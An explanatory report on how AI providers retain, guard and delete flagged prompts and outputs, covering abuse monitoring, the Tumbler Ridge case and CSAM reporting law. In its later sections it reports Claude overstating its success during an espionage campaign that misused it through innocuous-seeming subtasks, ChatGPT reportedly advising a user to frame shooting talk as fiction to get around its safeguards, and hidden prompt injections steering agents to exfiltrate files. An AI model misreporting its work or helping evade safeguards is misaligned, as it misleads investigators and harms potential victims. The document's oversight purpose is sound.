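# Retaining flagged AI prompts and outputs for oversight without spreading harmful content

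## Flagged prompts and outputs, and why keeping them is disputed

Companies that run chatbots and other language models screen what people type and what the models write back. When an exchange looks like a breach of the company's rules or of the law, an automated system or a person flags it. A flagged record is the stored copy of the prompt and output, along with the account, the time, the model version and the screening results. Requests for weapon instructions, scam scripts, threats and images of child abuse all get flagged, but so do some stories, history homework and private expressions of despair that resemble them.

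The company then has to decide whether to keep the record, who may read it, and when to delete it. Investigators, auditors and users who appeal a ban often need the original text. But the stored text is still harmful, and the record links it to someone's account.

### From prompt to flagged record

OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* lists automated detection and user reports as sources of flags, both backed by human review. Automated detection relies mostly on classifiers, programs that take in text and return a label or a score for how likely it is to break a given rule. According to Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026), the company's classifiers are versions of its Claude model, each prompted or specially trained to detect one type of violation, and several can run alongside a conversation at once. Anthropic also compares hashes of uploaded images,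 which are short fingerprints computed from a file, against databases of known child sexual abuse material (CSAM). A cryptographic hash, the strictest kind, changes if anything in the file changes, so it can also show whether a stored record is still intact.

Microsoft sells access to models from OpenAI and other companies through its Azure cloud. It has documented its abuse monitoring in enough detail that a single exchange between a user and a model can illustrate the whole pipeline.

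When a customer's application sends a prompt, classifiers score the prompt and the model's answer in real time, by category of harm and by severity. Microsoft uses four severity levels. The filter automatically blocks content at the highest level and often blocks the next, but it may flag low-severity content for review and still let it through. Whether an exchange was blocked or only flagged therefore affects what is stored. If the model refused, the record holds only the request, but the record of a flagged exchange that got through may contain the full dangerous output.

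A second system scores the customer's pattern of use across exchanges. Microsoft says the inputs include the frequency and severity of harmful content and signs of intent, such as repeated jailbreak attempts (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards). If the pattern looks abusive, the system may select a sample of the customer's exchanges for review. By default, another language model reviews the sample, and the monitoring system does not store the text that this model processes.

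Human reviewers step in when the automated review falls short of a confidence threshold or is unavailable. For this stage, Microsoft does keep the text, in a store that separates each customer's data. Once a manager approves access, an authorised employee looks up individual exchanges by request number and confirms or corrects their classification. If the employee confirms the abuse, Microsoft emails the customer, who usually gets a chance to explain or fix the problem. Severe or repeated abuse can lead to suspension.

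The employee in this example is a reviewer, a person who reads flagged records to confirm, correct or investigate them. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), the company's reviewers also read the surrounding conversation and look at behaviour over time. They may dismiss the flag or escalate it, and the outcome can be a ban or, where the risk to others seems imminent and credible, a report to the police. Many suspicions prove unfounded. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* notes that some content reported by users broke a different rule from the one alleged, and some broke none.

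### Flagged records and logs of all traffic

A store of flagged records is much smaller than a general log, although companies often describe both as abuse monitoring. An abuse-monitoring log contains the customer traffic, flagged or not, that a provider stores to detect misuse. By default, OpenAI generates these logs for all use of its API, and they may contain prompts, responses and classifier results. Google's *Abuse monitoring* describes a similar log for the Gemini API.

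Google uses both arrangements on its cloud platform. For its ordinary models, it may log a customer's prompts only after a classifier has detected suspicious activity that needs investigation. For the more capable outside models that it designates "Advanced AI", including Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT Astra, it logs every prompt and response.

A provider that keeps only flagged exchanges stores far fewer records than one that logs everything. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that a screening system for content about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons flagged 0.05% of exchanges when tested on Anthropic's production traffic. At that rate, a hypothetical provider handling 2 million exchanges a day would flag 1,000 of them. After thirty days it would hold 30,000 flagged records, compared with 60 million exchanges if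 it logged everything.

The 2 million is a round figure that assumes a provider with one narrow, precise classifier. At the 0.38% rate of an earlier version of the same system, only about 263,000 exchanges would produce 1,000 flags, and a provider that also screens for fraud, threats and self-harm would reach 1,000 sooner still. The count also depends heavily on what the provider treats as a flag. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a system in which a lightweight check screens all traffic and passes anything suspicious to a slower, more accurate classifier. In one version that Cunningham and colleagues tested, about 10% of traffic went on to this second stage. For the hypothetical provider that would be 200,000 exchanges a day, and a company that stored all of them as "flagged" would be keeping something close to a general log.

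Anthropic describes the 0.05% as the refusal rate on harmless queries, but the paper describes it as the flag rate on all production traffic. If both are right, most of the 1,000 daily flags would involve people who were doing nothing wrong.

Some customers want no log at all. Under zero data retention (ZDR), the provider does not store a customer's prompts and outputs after answering, with stated exceptions. OpenAI, for example, keeps an image for manual review if its scan detects possible CSAM, whatever the customer's settings. It also reserves the right to retain flagged content from particular customers when it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks. Microsoft's nearest equivalent, modified abuse monitoring, turns off both storage and human review.

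A provider can also keep an exchange's classification score, the number or label that a classifier gave it, instead of the text. The score takes up almost no space and reveals much less than the text. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* allows the company to keep the scores of flagged consumer chats for years longer than the chats themselves. A score is one kind of derived record, which is anything a provider keeps in place of the text. Other kinds include summaries, redacted copies and embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning).

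### Reasons to keep the record

Providers and outsiders give five main reasons for keeping flagged text: investigation, appeals, better classifiers, audits and legal duties.

Investigators need records because some misuse can't be identified from a single exchange. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of one prompt in the hope that one will work. It adds that espionage and data-extortion campaigns can be detected only when classifiers can look across many requests. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a network of accounts that posed as a dating agency to defraud young men in Indonesia. A request for a flirtatious message is unremarkable and becomes evidence only alongside the other accounts' requests. This is a strong argument, but it also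 supports keeping unflagged traffic, at least for a while, since the exchanges that complete the pattern may never have been flagged.

Appeals require keeping less, because the reviewer needs only the exchange that led to the ban and perhaps what came just before it. Between January and June 2026, Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans, about 11% of the appeals. Not all of those cases were about what a user wrote, because the company also bans accounts for other reasons, such as use from unsupported regions.

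On social media, many appeals are decided without the disputed content. Appeals Centre Europe hears users' disputes with Facebook, TikTok and other platforms under the EU's Digital Services Act. According to its *Transparency Report* (2026), it made more than 10,200 decisions in the year to March 2026, and in 72% of them it ruled for the user by default because the platform never provided the content. In the nearly 3,000 cases where it could review the content, it disagreed with the platform 59% of the time, though people who bring disputes are not a random sample of users. Content was missing most often in disputes over account suspensions, where more than 5,000 eligible disputes led to fewer than 150 decisions based on content. Deletion explains only part of this, and perhaps a small part, since Appeals Centre Europe calls the platforms "unable or unwilling" to hand the content over. A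 default ruling does not settle whether the user broke the rule, and these rulings do not bind the platform.

Companies differ on whether to use flagged text to improve classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues trained their early classifiers on synthetic data, and real flagged exchanges could show where such training goes wrong. Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* exempts flagged conversations from its limits on training, so the company may use them to train models for its safety team. Google rules out any training on its abuse logs, so improving classifiers gives a company with that policy little reason to keep flagged text.

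Auditors cannot tell from a score alone whether a provider applies its rules as it claims to. *RealGuard* (2026) presents a classifier that writes a short explanation with each verdict to help human reviewers, but warns that these explanations may be misleading. To catch a misleading explanation, someone has to compare it with the exchange. An outsider also needs reason to trust that the exchange is genuine. Chain of custody, the documented history of who held, opened or copied a piece of evidence, provides some assurance. So does a tamper-evident log, in which anyone can detect whether an entry was later altered or removed. Anthropic keeps a log, which it describes as tamper-proof, of each time staff access retained conversations.

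Finally, the law removes the company's discretion over some records. US providers must report apparent CSAM to the CyberTipline of the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 such reports for the first half of 2026, and Anthropic made 15,079. A court case can also lead to a legal hold, which requires the company to suspend deletion of records that may be evidence.

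### What each copy costs

Against these reasons stand the spread of the content, the loss of privacy, harm to reviewers and legal liability.

Some flagged outputs are information hazards, true information that can help someone cause harm. Working instructions for a weapon are as useful to a thief as to the person who asked for them, and a store of flagged outputs gathers such material in one place, already separated from harmless traffic. Stores of AI conversations have leaked. 404 Media's *Massive AI Chat App Leaked Millions of Users Private Conversations* describes a leak from the app Chat & Ask AI that exposed messages including questions about making methamphetamine. Maiberg (2026), in *Millions of peoples' privacy rights reportedly compromised in AI apps data breach*, reports that the security researcher who found the leak counted 300 million messages from more than 25 million users.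 A month later, according to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*, an autonomous hacking agent run by the firm CodeWall reached 46.5 million plaintext messages on the consultancy McKinsey's internal AI platform in less than two hours. Both were ordinary chat stores, so these cases show how much a single failure can expose, but not how well providers guard their flagged records.

The Chat & Ask AI messages also included requests for painless ways to die and for help with suicide notes. A safety classifier is likely to flag such conversations, and the flag itself reduces their privacy. By default, Anthropic employees cannot read retained conversations, but the company gives a flag as an example of what can allow human review. When classifiers err, strangers read the chats of many people who broke no rule.

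Reading this material can harm the reviewers as well, and *RealGuard* counts safeguards for them among the requirements for handling safety data.

Holding CSAM is generally a crime, even for study, so a provider may keep it only within legal limits. Authorities can also demand any text the provider has stored. OpenAI counted 146 government requests for user content in the first half of 2026. Microsoft acknowledges that some business customers have no legal right to let it store their prompts for human review. One remedy for stored data is a customer-managed key, an encryption key that the customer controls and that the provider's staff need to read the text. Google does not use such keys for its abuse-monitoring logs.

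### Deleting everything, keeping everything

Immediate deletion would remove most of these problems, because there would be nothing for thieves to steal or reviewers to read. But a banned user could not get a proper appeal, and an investigator could not connect this week's requests with last week's. Detection might also suffer, and Microsoft warns that it "may be less accurate" without human review. The provider would still face liability, because it would be destroying material it is legally required to report or preserve.

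Keeping everything is the best option for investigators, and it lets auditors look for misuse that the classifiers missed. It adds little for appeals, which concern exchanges the provider has already flagged. The hypothetical provider would have to guard 2,000 exchanges for every flagged one. Indefinite storage would also leave it holding illegal images it is not allowed to keep and personal conversations it no longer has a reason to hold.

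Customers have already resisted a much milder form of general retention. From June 9, 2026, Anthropic required organisations with zero data retention (ZDR) to accept thirty days' storage of all prompts and outputs if they wanted to use its most capable models. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that the company changed course under pressure from business customers less than three months after those models came out. Anthropic now lets organisations use Fable with ZDR if it has notified them that they are eligible. The thirty-day rule still applies to the rest.

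## What an investigation needs from the record

A company that neither deletes a flagged exchange nor keeps all of it has to choose which parts to store. It makes sense to start with what an investigator will later need to know, which is mostly the answers to five questions.

| Question | Fields that answer it |
| --- | --- |
| What did the user request? | The full prompt, with uploaded files and the earlier turns of the conversation |
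| What did the model give? | The full output or refusal, and the model version |
| Who asked? | The account, its sign-up and payment details, and the device and network behind it |
| What else did they ask? | The account's other exchanges, with times, and any linked accounts |
| What did the safeguards do? | Each classifier's version and score, the threshold in force, and whether the system blocked, flagged or passed the exchange |

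Investigators may need a prompt's timestamp and the user's earlier messages to understand its significance, as in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. According to Mother Jones (2026), a local television station obtained the accused gunman's ChatGPT conversations from a state's attorney's office. Three minutes before the shooting began, he asked how to take the safety off a shotgun, and the chatbot told him. Any new owner might ask the same question, but the time of the request, compared with the police timeline, ties it to the attack. His earlier questions about when the student union would be busiest suggest planning.

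If a provider keeps only the prompts to limit how much dangerous text it holds, nobody can tell whether the model refused or gave full instructions. Rerunning the prompt would not recover the lost answer, because a model's answers vary from one run to the next and companies replace their models every few months.

The safeguard fields matter most when a dangerous exchange got past the safeguards. If a classifier scored the exchange just below the threshold, the company may have set the threshold too high. A score near zero suggests that the classifier did not recognise the danger, and moving the threshold would not fix that.

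### The Tumbler Ridge case

The best-documented dispute over a flagged record began in June 2025, when OpenAI's automated system flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, of Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The account described scenarios involving gun violence at length. Human reviewers had to decide whether the user had broken the rules and whether to tell the police. About a dozen employees debated a referral, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited in *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town where OpenAI failed to alert police* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

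OpenAI banned the account and did not contact the police. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, later explained in a letter to Canada's AI minister that the company had not identified "credible and imminent planning", its threshold for a referral. Giansante points out in *The Tumbler Ridge Shooting and Canada's AI Accountability Gap* that no clear legal framework required AI companies to report such conversations.

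Van Rootselaar opened a second account. OpenAI had a system for catching banned users who come back, but it missed her. On 10 February 2026, aged 18, she killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home, then five pupils and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and finally herself.

Two days later, OpenAI began contacting the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP). It had no direct contact there, and meadowlakeNOW (2026) reports that it asked the provincial government for one. After police released the shooter's name, OpenAI found the second account and handed that over too. Meanwhile, according to a B.C. government statement (2026), police were seeking orders to make AI companies and social media platforms preserve possible evidence. By 26 February, Premier David Eby was telling reporters that police had the ChatGPT transcripts, CP24 reported.

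O'Leary's letter, which has the same date, describes referral criteria that OpenAI had made "more flexible" because a user may be close to violence without discussing a target, weapon or time with a chatbot. Mental health and behavioural experts now help with difficult cases. The company also promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of returning users and periodic checks on the thresholds of its automated systems. O'Leary wrote that, under the new criteria, OpenAI would refer the account it had banned in June 2025.

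In April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologized in a letter to the town, writing, "I am deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement" (Turki, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter*). Eby called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient".

Since then, much of the argument has been about who may see the record. Families of seven victims sued OpenAI in April, thirty people who had been at the school followed on 2 September, and the province sued on 21 September. Weichel (2026) reports in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* that the province had asked for the conversations and OpenAI had refused. The provincial privacy commissioner also ordered the company to produce records in September. OpenAI has asked the Supreme Court of British Columbia to review that order, according to La Presse Canadienne's *OpenAI conteste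 une décision concernant la tuerie de Tumbler Ridge* (2026).

The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that on 3 December a federal judge in California ruled against OpenAI's request to keep the chat logs sealed. She ordered their release on 8 December, except for conversations about weapons and explosives, which the parties may propose to file under seal. She declined to redact other exchanges that the plaintiffs wanted hidden because of their sexual content. She wrote that ChatGPT's responses to someone who had identified herself as a minor were "a central issue" in the cases. A log of prompts alone would have omitted those responses.

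### Retention and judgement at Tumbler Ridge

OpenAI's staff had the flagged conversations in June 2025, debated them and decided that they fell below the threshold, so a missing record does not explain why the company stayed silent. According to O'Leary, the same conversations would meet the revised criteria, so the difference is in the rule. Her assurance deserves some caution, since she gave it just over two weeks after the attack, when the outcome was known and ministers were demanding changes.

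It is harder to say whether a referral would have saved anyone. The province argues in its lawsuit that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy." But local police already knew of other worrying behaviour. They had gone to Van Rootselaar's home in 2023 after she started a fire, and they had also confiscated guns from the house and later returned them, though these were not the guns she used. Mother Jones concludes that the effect of a report is "difficult to know". A referral would at least have let police combine what they knew with what OpenAI knew.

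The plaintiffs also dispute who made the decision. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) describes their complaints, which allege that OpenAI's investigators found a credible threat and recommended telling the RCMP, but that the company's global affairs team, led by Chris Lehane, overruled them. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, says it is "absolutely false" that Lehane took part in the decision, and denies that public relations played any role. No court has tested the allegations.

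To settle this dispute, a court would need a record of how OpenAI decided: who read the conversations, what they recommended, which version of the rule they applied, and who made the final decision and why. The chats alone would not be enough, even if OpenAI kept all of them. A company that keeps the chats but leaves its deliberation scattered across meetings and private messages will struggle to show that it acted in good faith, even if it did.

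Better retention might have helped with the second account. A company can recognise a returning banned user only if it has kept something that identifies them, such as an email address, a phone number, a payment card or a device. OpenAI has not explained why its system failed. The necessary details may have been missing, or Van Rootselaar may have supplied new ones, in which case longer storage would have made no difference. OpenAI did find the account once it had her name, so some stored detail probably linked the account to her name, but a name alone is a poor basis for automatic bans. Outsiders cannot check how many accounts there were. Giansante writes of "various accounts", while OpenAI has acknowledged two.

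A company can also review old records when its rules change. O'Leary wrote in February that OpenAI had started refining its criteria with outside experts "several months ago". If the new criteria were in force before the attack, the company could have reviewed its earlier bans and found the June account. Global News asked exactly when the changes took effect and got no answer.

In March the AI minister, Evan Solomon, asked OpenAI to look again at every message it had flagged in the past year and reconsider whether to refer it to the RCMP, according to *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026). Altman told him that reassessments were already under way. A company that deleted flagged text after thirty days could have reread only messages from the last month. Keeping the text only makes such a review possible, and the harder question at OpenAI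 is whether anyone thought to do one before February.

### Misuse that shows only across many requests

At Tumbler Ridge a single account contained enough to raise alarm. In other cases no single exchange would worry a reviewer.

Anthropic reported in November 2025 that, two months earlier, it had detected a group using its coding agent Claude Code to try to break into about thirty organisations. It judged the group to be backed by the Chinese state. A few of the attempts succeeded. The attackers divided the work into small technical tasks that looked innocent individually, and told Claude it was running defensive tests for a legitimate cybersecurity firm. Real security firms make the same requests every day, so a classifier that saw only one of them would have had little evidence of an attack. Anthropic spent about ten days working out the extent of the operation, banning accounts as it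 found them and notifying the affected organisations, which it could hardly have done without records that identified the targets.

Accumulated requests can justify a review when a single request would not. Suppose one user in 10,000 is an attacker, and attackers are twice as likely as other users to send a certain kind of request, such as one to scan a network for weak points. After one such request, the odds that its sender is an attacker rise to about 1 in 5,000, which would not justify a flag. Each further request doubles the odds. After fifteen requests, they are roughly 3 to 1 in favour of an attacker, and a reviewer should certainly take a look.

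If the provider deletes each exchange as soon as it has answered, every request starts again from 1 in 10,000, and the fifteenth looks no more suspicious than the first. The attacker can get much the same result by spreading the requests over five accounts. With three requests each, no account gets past about 1 in 1,250 unless the provider can link them. The identifying fields therefore matter as much here as they did for Van Rootselaar's second account.

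Real evidence builds up more slowly than this because one person's requests are not independent. An honest security tester also sends scans in batches. A provider could keep only the running odds and discard the text, but once the odds crossed the threshold, a reviewer would have no text to help tell the tester from the spy.

The length of storage also limits what investigators can see. Under Anthropic's thirty-day rule, an attacker who sent one revealing request a week without triggering a flag would never have more than five requests stored at once. Activity that nobody monitors leaves no record, and a source in the AI industry told Mother Jones that business customers' accounts are often "a total blind spot" for AI companies.

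### Why mistaken flags need a record too

A banned user cannot meaningfully appeal if the company has deleted the text that led to the ban. The user may remember what they wrote or have a copy, but the company cannot check whether the user edited the copy. If the company kept only a label such as "violent planning", a second reviewer can confirm only that a classifier produced that label.

Reviewers need the conversation that led up to a flagged exchange, because the exchange alone may not show whether a request for fiction is genuine. If a novelist asks a chatbot for help with a scene about a school shooting, the flagged exchange may look like planning, while the previous twenty turns contain the outline of the book. Earlier turns would also help expose someone using fiction as cover. ChatGPT reportedly advised Van Rootselaar that she could get around its safeguards by describing mass shootings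 as fictional or hypothetical, according to Mother Jones articles summarised by The Canadian Press.

The stakes are higher when a flag can lead to a police visit. OpenAI no longer expects a user to discuss a target, means and timing before it refers them to the police, so it will probably refer more people who are dangerous and more who are harmless. Michael German, a civil liberties advocate and former FBI agent, told Mother Jones that this kind of monitoring "produces lots of false alarms". Someone who has to explain a conversation to the police is in a weak position if the police have an extract and the company has deleted the rest.

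A company also needs records to find mistakes that nobody complains about. About 11 million of Anthropic's bans in the first half of 2026 went unchallenged. An error rate of 1%, assumed here for illustration, would mean about 110,000 wrongly banned accounts, more than twice the number of bans the company overturned on appeal. To find the real rate, a company would have to reread the exchanges behind a random sample of unchallenged bans, which it can do only if it still has those exchanges.

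None of this requires indefinite storage. For an appeal, the company has to keep the flagged exchange and its context until the user's time to challenge the decision runs out or, if the user appeals, until the company has ruled. A sample for measuring errors can be small. But the company has to keep text from people who did nothing wrong, because it cannot know in advance which flags were mistaken.

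### Records of what agents do

An AI agent is a model that can use software tools to run commands, edit files, open web pages and send messages, often for hours after a single instruction. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90% of the work in the espionage campaign. The human operators stepped in at only a handful of points, so a transcript of what they typed would have left out most of the intrusion.

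For an agent, the record has to include every tool call, with the name of the tool, the exact command or message the model sent, the result and the time. Where several agents work together, it should identify which one made the call and which agent or person gave that agent the task. It should also show whether a human approved the action or the agent had standing permission to take it.

An investigation needs the results returned by the agent's tools, which show what the agent actually got, because the agent's own summary can be wrong. Anthropic found that Claude sometimes overstated its success during the campaign, for example by claiming to have obtained login details that didn't work. An investigator who relied on those reports would have warned some organisations about break-ins that never happened.

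Investigators also need tool results to assign blame. An agent that reads a web page or an email may follow instructions that an outsider has hidden there. If it then sends a company's files to a stranger, the action will look criminal even though the user's prompt looks innocent. Only the text of the page or email shows where the instruction came from, and without it the provider might ban the user, who is a victim of the attack.

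Providers can capture much of this without a separate system, because a tool call is model output and its result goes back to the model as input. A log of complete inputs and outputs therefore contains both, provided the company stores all that passed through the model and not just what appeared in the chat window. Anthropic's thirty-day rule also covers organisations that run Claude Code with the models concerned.

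Such a log still covers only what passes through the provider's system. When an agent runs on a customer's computer, the provider sees the command and whatever the computer sends back, but evidence of what the command changed stays in the customer's logs. To reconstruct the event, an investigator has to match the two sets of logs, which is far easier if both use the same identifier for each action. The provider's log will also include whatever data the agent handled, which in an espionage case can include victims' passwords and stolen documents. The provider then has to protect those too.

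## How stored copies of harmful content spread, and the rules for each kind

A company can guard its store of flagged records well and still lose control of them, because staff working on a case copy the text into other systems. They usually do this for ordinary reasons, such as asking a colleague's opinion or showing an engineer what went wrong.

A deletion rule that covers only the safety team's store leaves copies in other systems. Suppose a reviewer pastes a dangerous answer from that store into a ticket, an entry in the software that a team uses to assign and track work. The software emails the full text to six colleagues who follow the ticket, and one of them posts it in a chat channel to ask for advice. There are now nine copies in four systems, including the original. If each system makes a full backup every night and keeps it for thirty days, the backups will hold another 270 copies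 a month later, though many backup systems save only what has changed since the night before and would hold fewer. When the company deletes the original on schedule, the other eight live copies remain, and every new full backup includes them.

Something similar happened at TikTok, where staff used Lark, a workplace chat tool owned by the parent company, ByteDance. In October 2019, employees posted abusive images of young girls in Lark while discussing whether to ban the accounts that had shared them, according to a New York Times investigation of internal company documents, republished in the NZ Herald. A spokesperson said that staff were instructed never to share such content and to report it to a specialist child safety team. Pixel Envy's *Internal TikTok and ByteDance Reports Say Some Non-China User Data Is Stored* quotes the investigation as saying that sensitive user data was in many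 cases open to Lark groups with thousands of members. If the instruction was already in force in 2019, these employees broke it and Lark did not stop them.

### Closing the routes

| Route | How the copy arises | Control |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tickets | Someone attaches the exchange or pastes it into the description | The ticket carries a record number and a link to the store |
| Screenshots | A reviewer captures the screen to show a colleague | The viewer blocks screen capture and prints the reader's name across the text |
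| Chat messages | Someone pastes the text to get a quick opinion | The viewer blocks copying, and a filter stops messages that match flagged records |
| Backups | Nightly copies outlive the original | Backups expire on the same schedule, or become unreadable when it ends |
| Contractor tools | An outside firm loads a batch into its own software | Contractors work in the company's viewer, with exports turned off |
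| Classifier training sets | Engineers copy flagged text in bulk | A gated dataset has named users, an expiry date and a record number on every row |
| Evaluation sets | Teams reuse real exchanges to test new models | The set leaves out the dangerous answers, or its owner runs the tests and shares only scores |
| Published examples | A paper or safety report quotes a real exchange | An expert from outside the project checks the text before release |

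Sharing a link instead of a copy keeps the record in one place, where the company can see who opens it and remove it with a single deletion. The store has to check the identity of each person who follows the link and block the automatic previews that many chat tools fetch and save. Access also has to be quick, because a reviewer who must wait a day for permission will ask a colleague for a screenshot instead.

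Software can't stop someone from photographing a screen, but displaying the reader's name across the text makes a leaked photo traceable. This should discourage careless sharing more than determined theft.

Backups are designed to preserve data after the original is deleted, which makes it hard to remove a record completely. One solution is to encrypt each record with its own key and keep the keys out of the ordinary backups. When the retention period ends, the company destroys the key, and every backup of that record becomes unreadable. Destroying the key doesn't affect text that someone has already pasted into a ticket, so the company also needs the controls on copying.

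Links are little use to engineers training a classifier, because the training software needs the text itself. The record number on each row of training data lets them find and remove an exchange when its retention period ends or a user wins an appeal. Removing the row does not undo the training, and a language model trained on dangerous text can sometimes reproduce parts of it, so the trained classifier needs protection too.

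Evaluation sets tend to be kept longer and shared more widely than training sets, because they are used to put the same questions to every new model. In most cases they need to contain only the prompts, since the model being tested supplies its own answers.

Nobody can recall a dataset once it is public. LAION-5B, released in 2022, was a list of links to more than five billion online images, which developers used to train image generators. In December 2023, researchers at Stanford reported that it included links to more than a thousand confirmed images of child abuse. LAION, the German non-profit that published it, took the list down, but people had been downloading it for more than a year and could still follow any link that worked. Sharing links instead of copies protects the material only if someone controls access to the linked files.

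These controls reduce the number of copies, but the kind of content determines whether the company may hold even one copy and what it must do with that copy.

### Reporting and preserving child abuse images

Since possessing CSAM is generally a crime, a US company's main way to hold it lawfully is to report it.

The duty to report comes from section 2258A of title 18 of the US Code. Under the current text, as given in Counsel Stack's *Reporting requirements of providers*, a provider must report an apparent offence "as soon as reasonably possible after obtaining actual knowledge" of it. Reports go to the CyberTipline of the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the national clearinghouse. Providers have no duty to search for such material, as PolicyRisk's *Title 18, §2258A* notes, so a company that never looks may never have anything to report.

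In 2024 Congress passed the *Revising Existing Procedures On Reporting via Technology Act* (2024), or REPORT Act, which requires providers to preserve the contents of a completed report for one year, up from 90 days. They must also preserve other files that give context, which for an AI company could include the surrounding conversation. Since May 2025 they have had to store all this in a way consistent with the Cybersecurity Framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The framework is a general guide to managing security risks, so providers can still decide many of the details.

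The Act sets more specific rules for outside contractors that store images for NCMEC. These contractors must give access to as few employees as possible, use end-to-end encryption or an equivalent, and undergo an independent security audit every year. AI companies do not have to meet these conditions, although section 2258A requires them to keep preserved files secure and limit access. An AI company could reasonably adopt the contractors' rules anyway, since it holds the same kind of material.

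The REPORT Act also raised the fines for a provider that knowingly fails to report. The limit for a first failure rose from $150,000 to $850,000 for services with at least 100 million monthly users, and to $600,000 for smaller ones. Later failures can cost up to $1 million.

Congress extended the reporting duty to the sex trafficking of minors and to enticement, which means persuading a minor into sexual activity. US law defines CSAM as visual material, but text alone could now require a report, for example when a user asks a chatbot to help write messages enticing a real child.

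After the year ends, a provider may keep the reported material if its purpose is to reduce or prevent the online sexual exploitation of children. That purpose might cover training a classifier on the images, but the Act does not mention training, and a company that misread it could be committing a serious crime. The Act seems even less likely to protect a screenshot in a chat channel. Anyone who finds such a copy should alert the specialist team and leave the image alone, because forwarding it as proof creates another copy.

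According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the reporting duty is also why the company keeps images flagged as possible CSAM even under ZDR. A classifier flags only potential CSAM, so some of these images will be innocent. If a hospital submits a clinical photograph of a child, OpenAI could keep it even though the hospital expected it not to be stored.

### Matching images so that nobody has to look again

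Cryptographic hashes work poorly for finding copies of a picture, because resizing it or saving it in another format changes the hash completely. Matching systems therefore often use perceptual hashes, which stay nearly the same when a picture looks nearly the same. To make one, the software shrinks the picture to a small grey version, measures the broad pattern of light and dark, and records it as a string of ones and zeros.

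PDQ, a method that Facebook released in 2019, produces a string of 256 0s and 1s from a picture. The strings for two unrelated pictures will differ in about 128 places by chance. A resized copy usually differs from the original in only a few places, and Facebook suggests treating a difference of up to about 30 as a match. A higher limit would catch more altered copies but also produce more false matches.

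A trained analyst confirms once that an image is illegal and adds its hash to a shared list. Any company with the list can then recognise the image without opening it or keeping illegal images for comparison. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds abuse images and works to have them removed, offers small businesses a matching tool called *Image Intercept*. OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025) lists hash matching among the company's safeguards, along with IWF blocklists and a classifier from Thorn, an American child protection non-profit.

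British border officers use the same principle to search phones. The UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* factsheet (2026) describes a scan of about 15 seconds that compares a device's contents with a police database of millions of known files. If the scan finds a match, the officer gets an alert but does not see the image. An AI company could run a similar scan over its ticket, email and chat systems to find stray copies.

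Hash matching works only on known images, so it can catch an old picture that a user uploads but will miss one that a model has just generated. The IWF identified 3,443 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, more than 260 times as many as the year before. A classifier has to flag new material, and a person has to look at it at least once. New rules from Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, will require large platforms to search publicly shared content for abuse images that nobody has yet hashed. Martin (2026), in *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules*, reports that these rules will take effect in February 2027 if Parliament approves them.

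In the US, a provider's decision not to view a flagged image can complicate a prosecution. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), Google reported four images because their hashes matched images its staff had seen before, but no employee opened the four files. A federal appeals court ruled that the police should have obtained a warrant before viewing them. Other appeals courts have allowed such searches without one. If a provider spares its reviewers from viewing an image, investigators may therefore need a warrant, which seems a reasonable tradeoff when the image is already well known.

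### Testing whether a model will produce illegal images

Hash lists help identify images that already exist. A developer also wants to know whether its model could be made to produce new ones, but a successful test creates an illegal image.

The legal scholar Riana Pfefferkorn argues in Tech Policy Press' *How Congress Could Stifle the Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* that Americans who test AI models for this material work "with one hand tied behind their backs". Arkansas and some other states exempt such testing from their own laws, but federal law still applies, so she wants Congress to pass a narrow exemption. OpenAI's *Child Protection Blueprint* asks for state laws to protect good-faith prevention work, which on its own would leave the federal risk in place. The Tech Coalition's industry guidance, *How red teaming can help reduce child safety risks in generative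 AI*, advises companies to stay within the law and settle their reporting procedures before testing begins.

The UK's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* allows the Secretary of State to authorise testers and to make regulations giving them a defence against charges such as making or possessing indecent images of children. This power took effect on 29 June 2026, but ministers do not appear to have made any regulations yet. Until they do, testers have no new defence.

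Under the UK government's plans, ministers could authorise AI developers and charities such as the IWF as testers, according to its *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*. In Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025), a minister promised "strict mandatory operational safeguards" and a parliamentary vote on the regulations. Testers who break their conditions could lose their authorisation or face a fine. PublicTechnology's *New laws aim to tackle AI generated child abuse material* (2025) reported that the government also planned an expert group to prevent leaks and look after the researchers.

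It is still unclear how long testers may keep the images they generate. An earlier version of the clause expressly covered the "retention of information", according to the UK government's *Crime and Policing Bill Supplementary Delegated Powers Memorandum*, but the final Act refers more loosely to activities "in connection with" testing. The defence is for people who test technology, so it would not obviously help a provider that wanted to archive what its users had requested.

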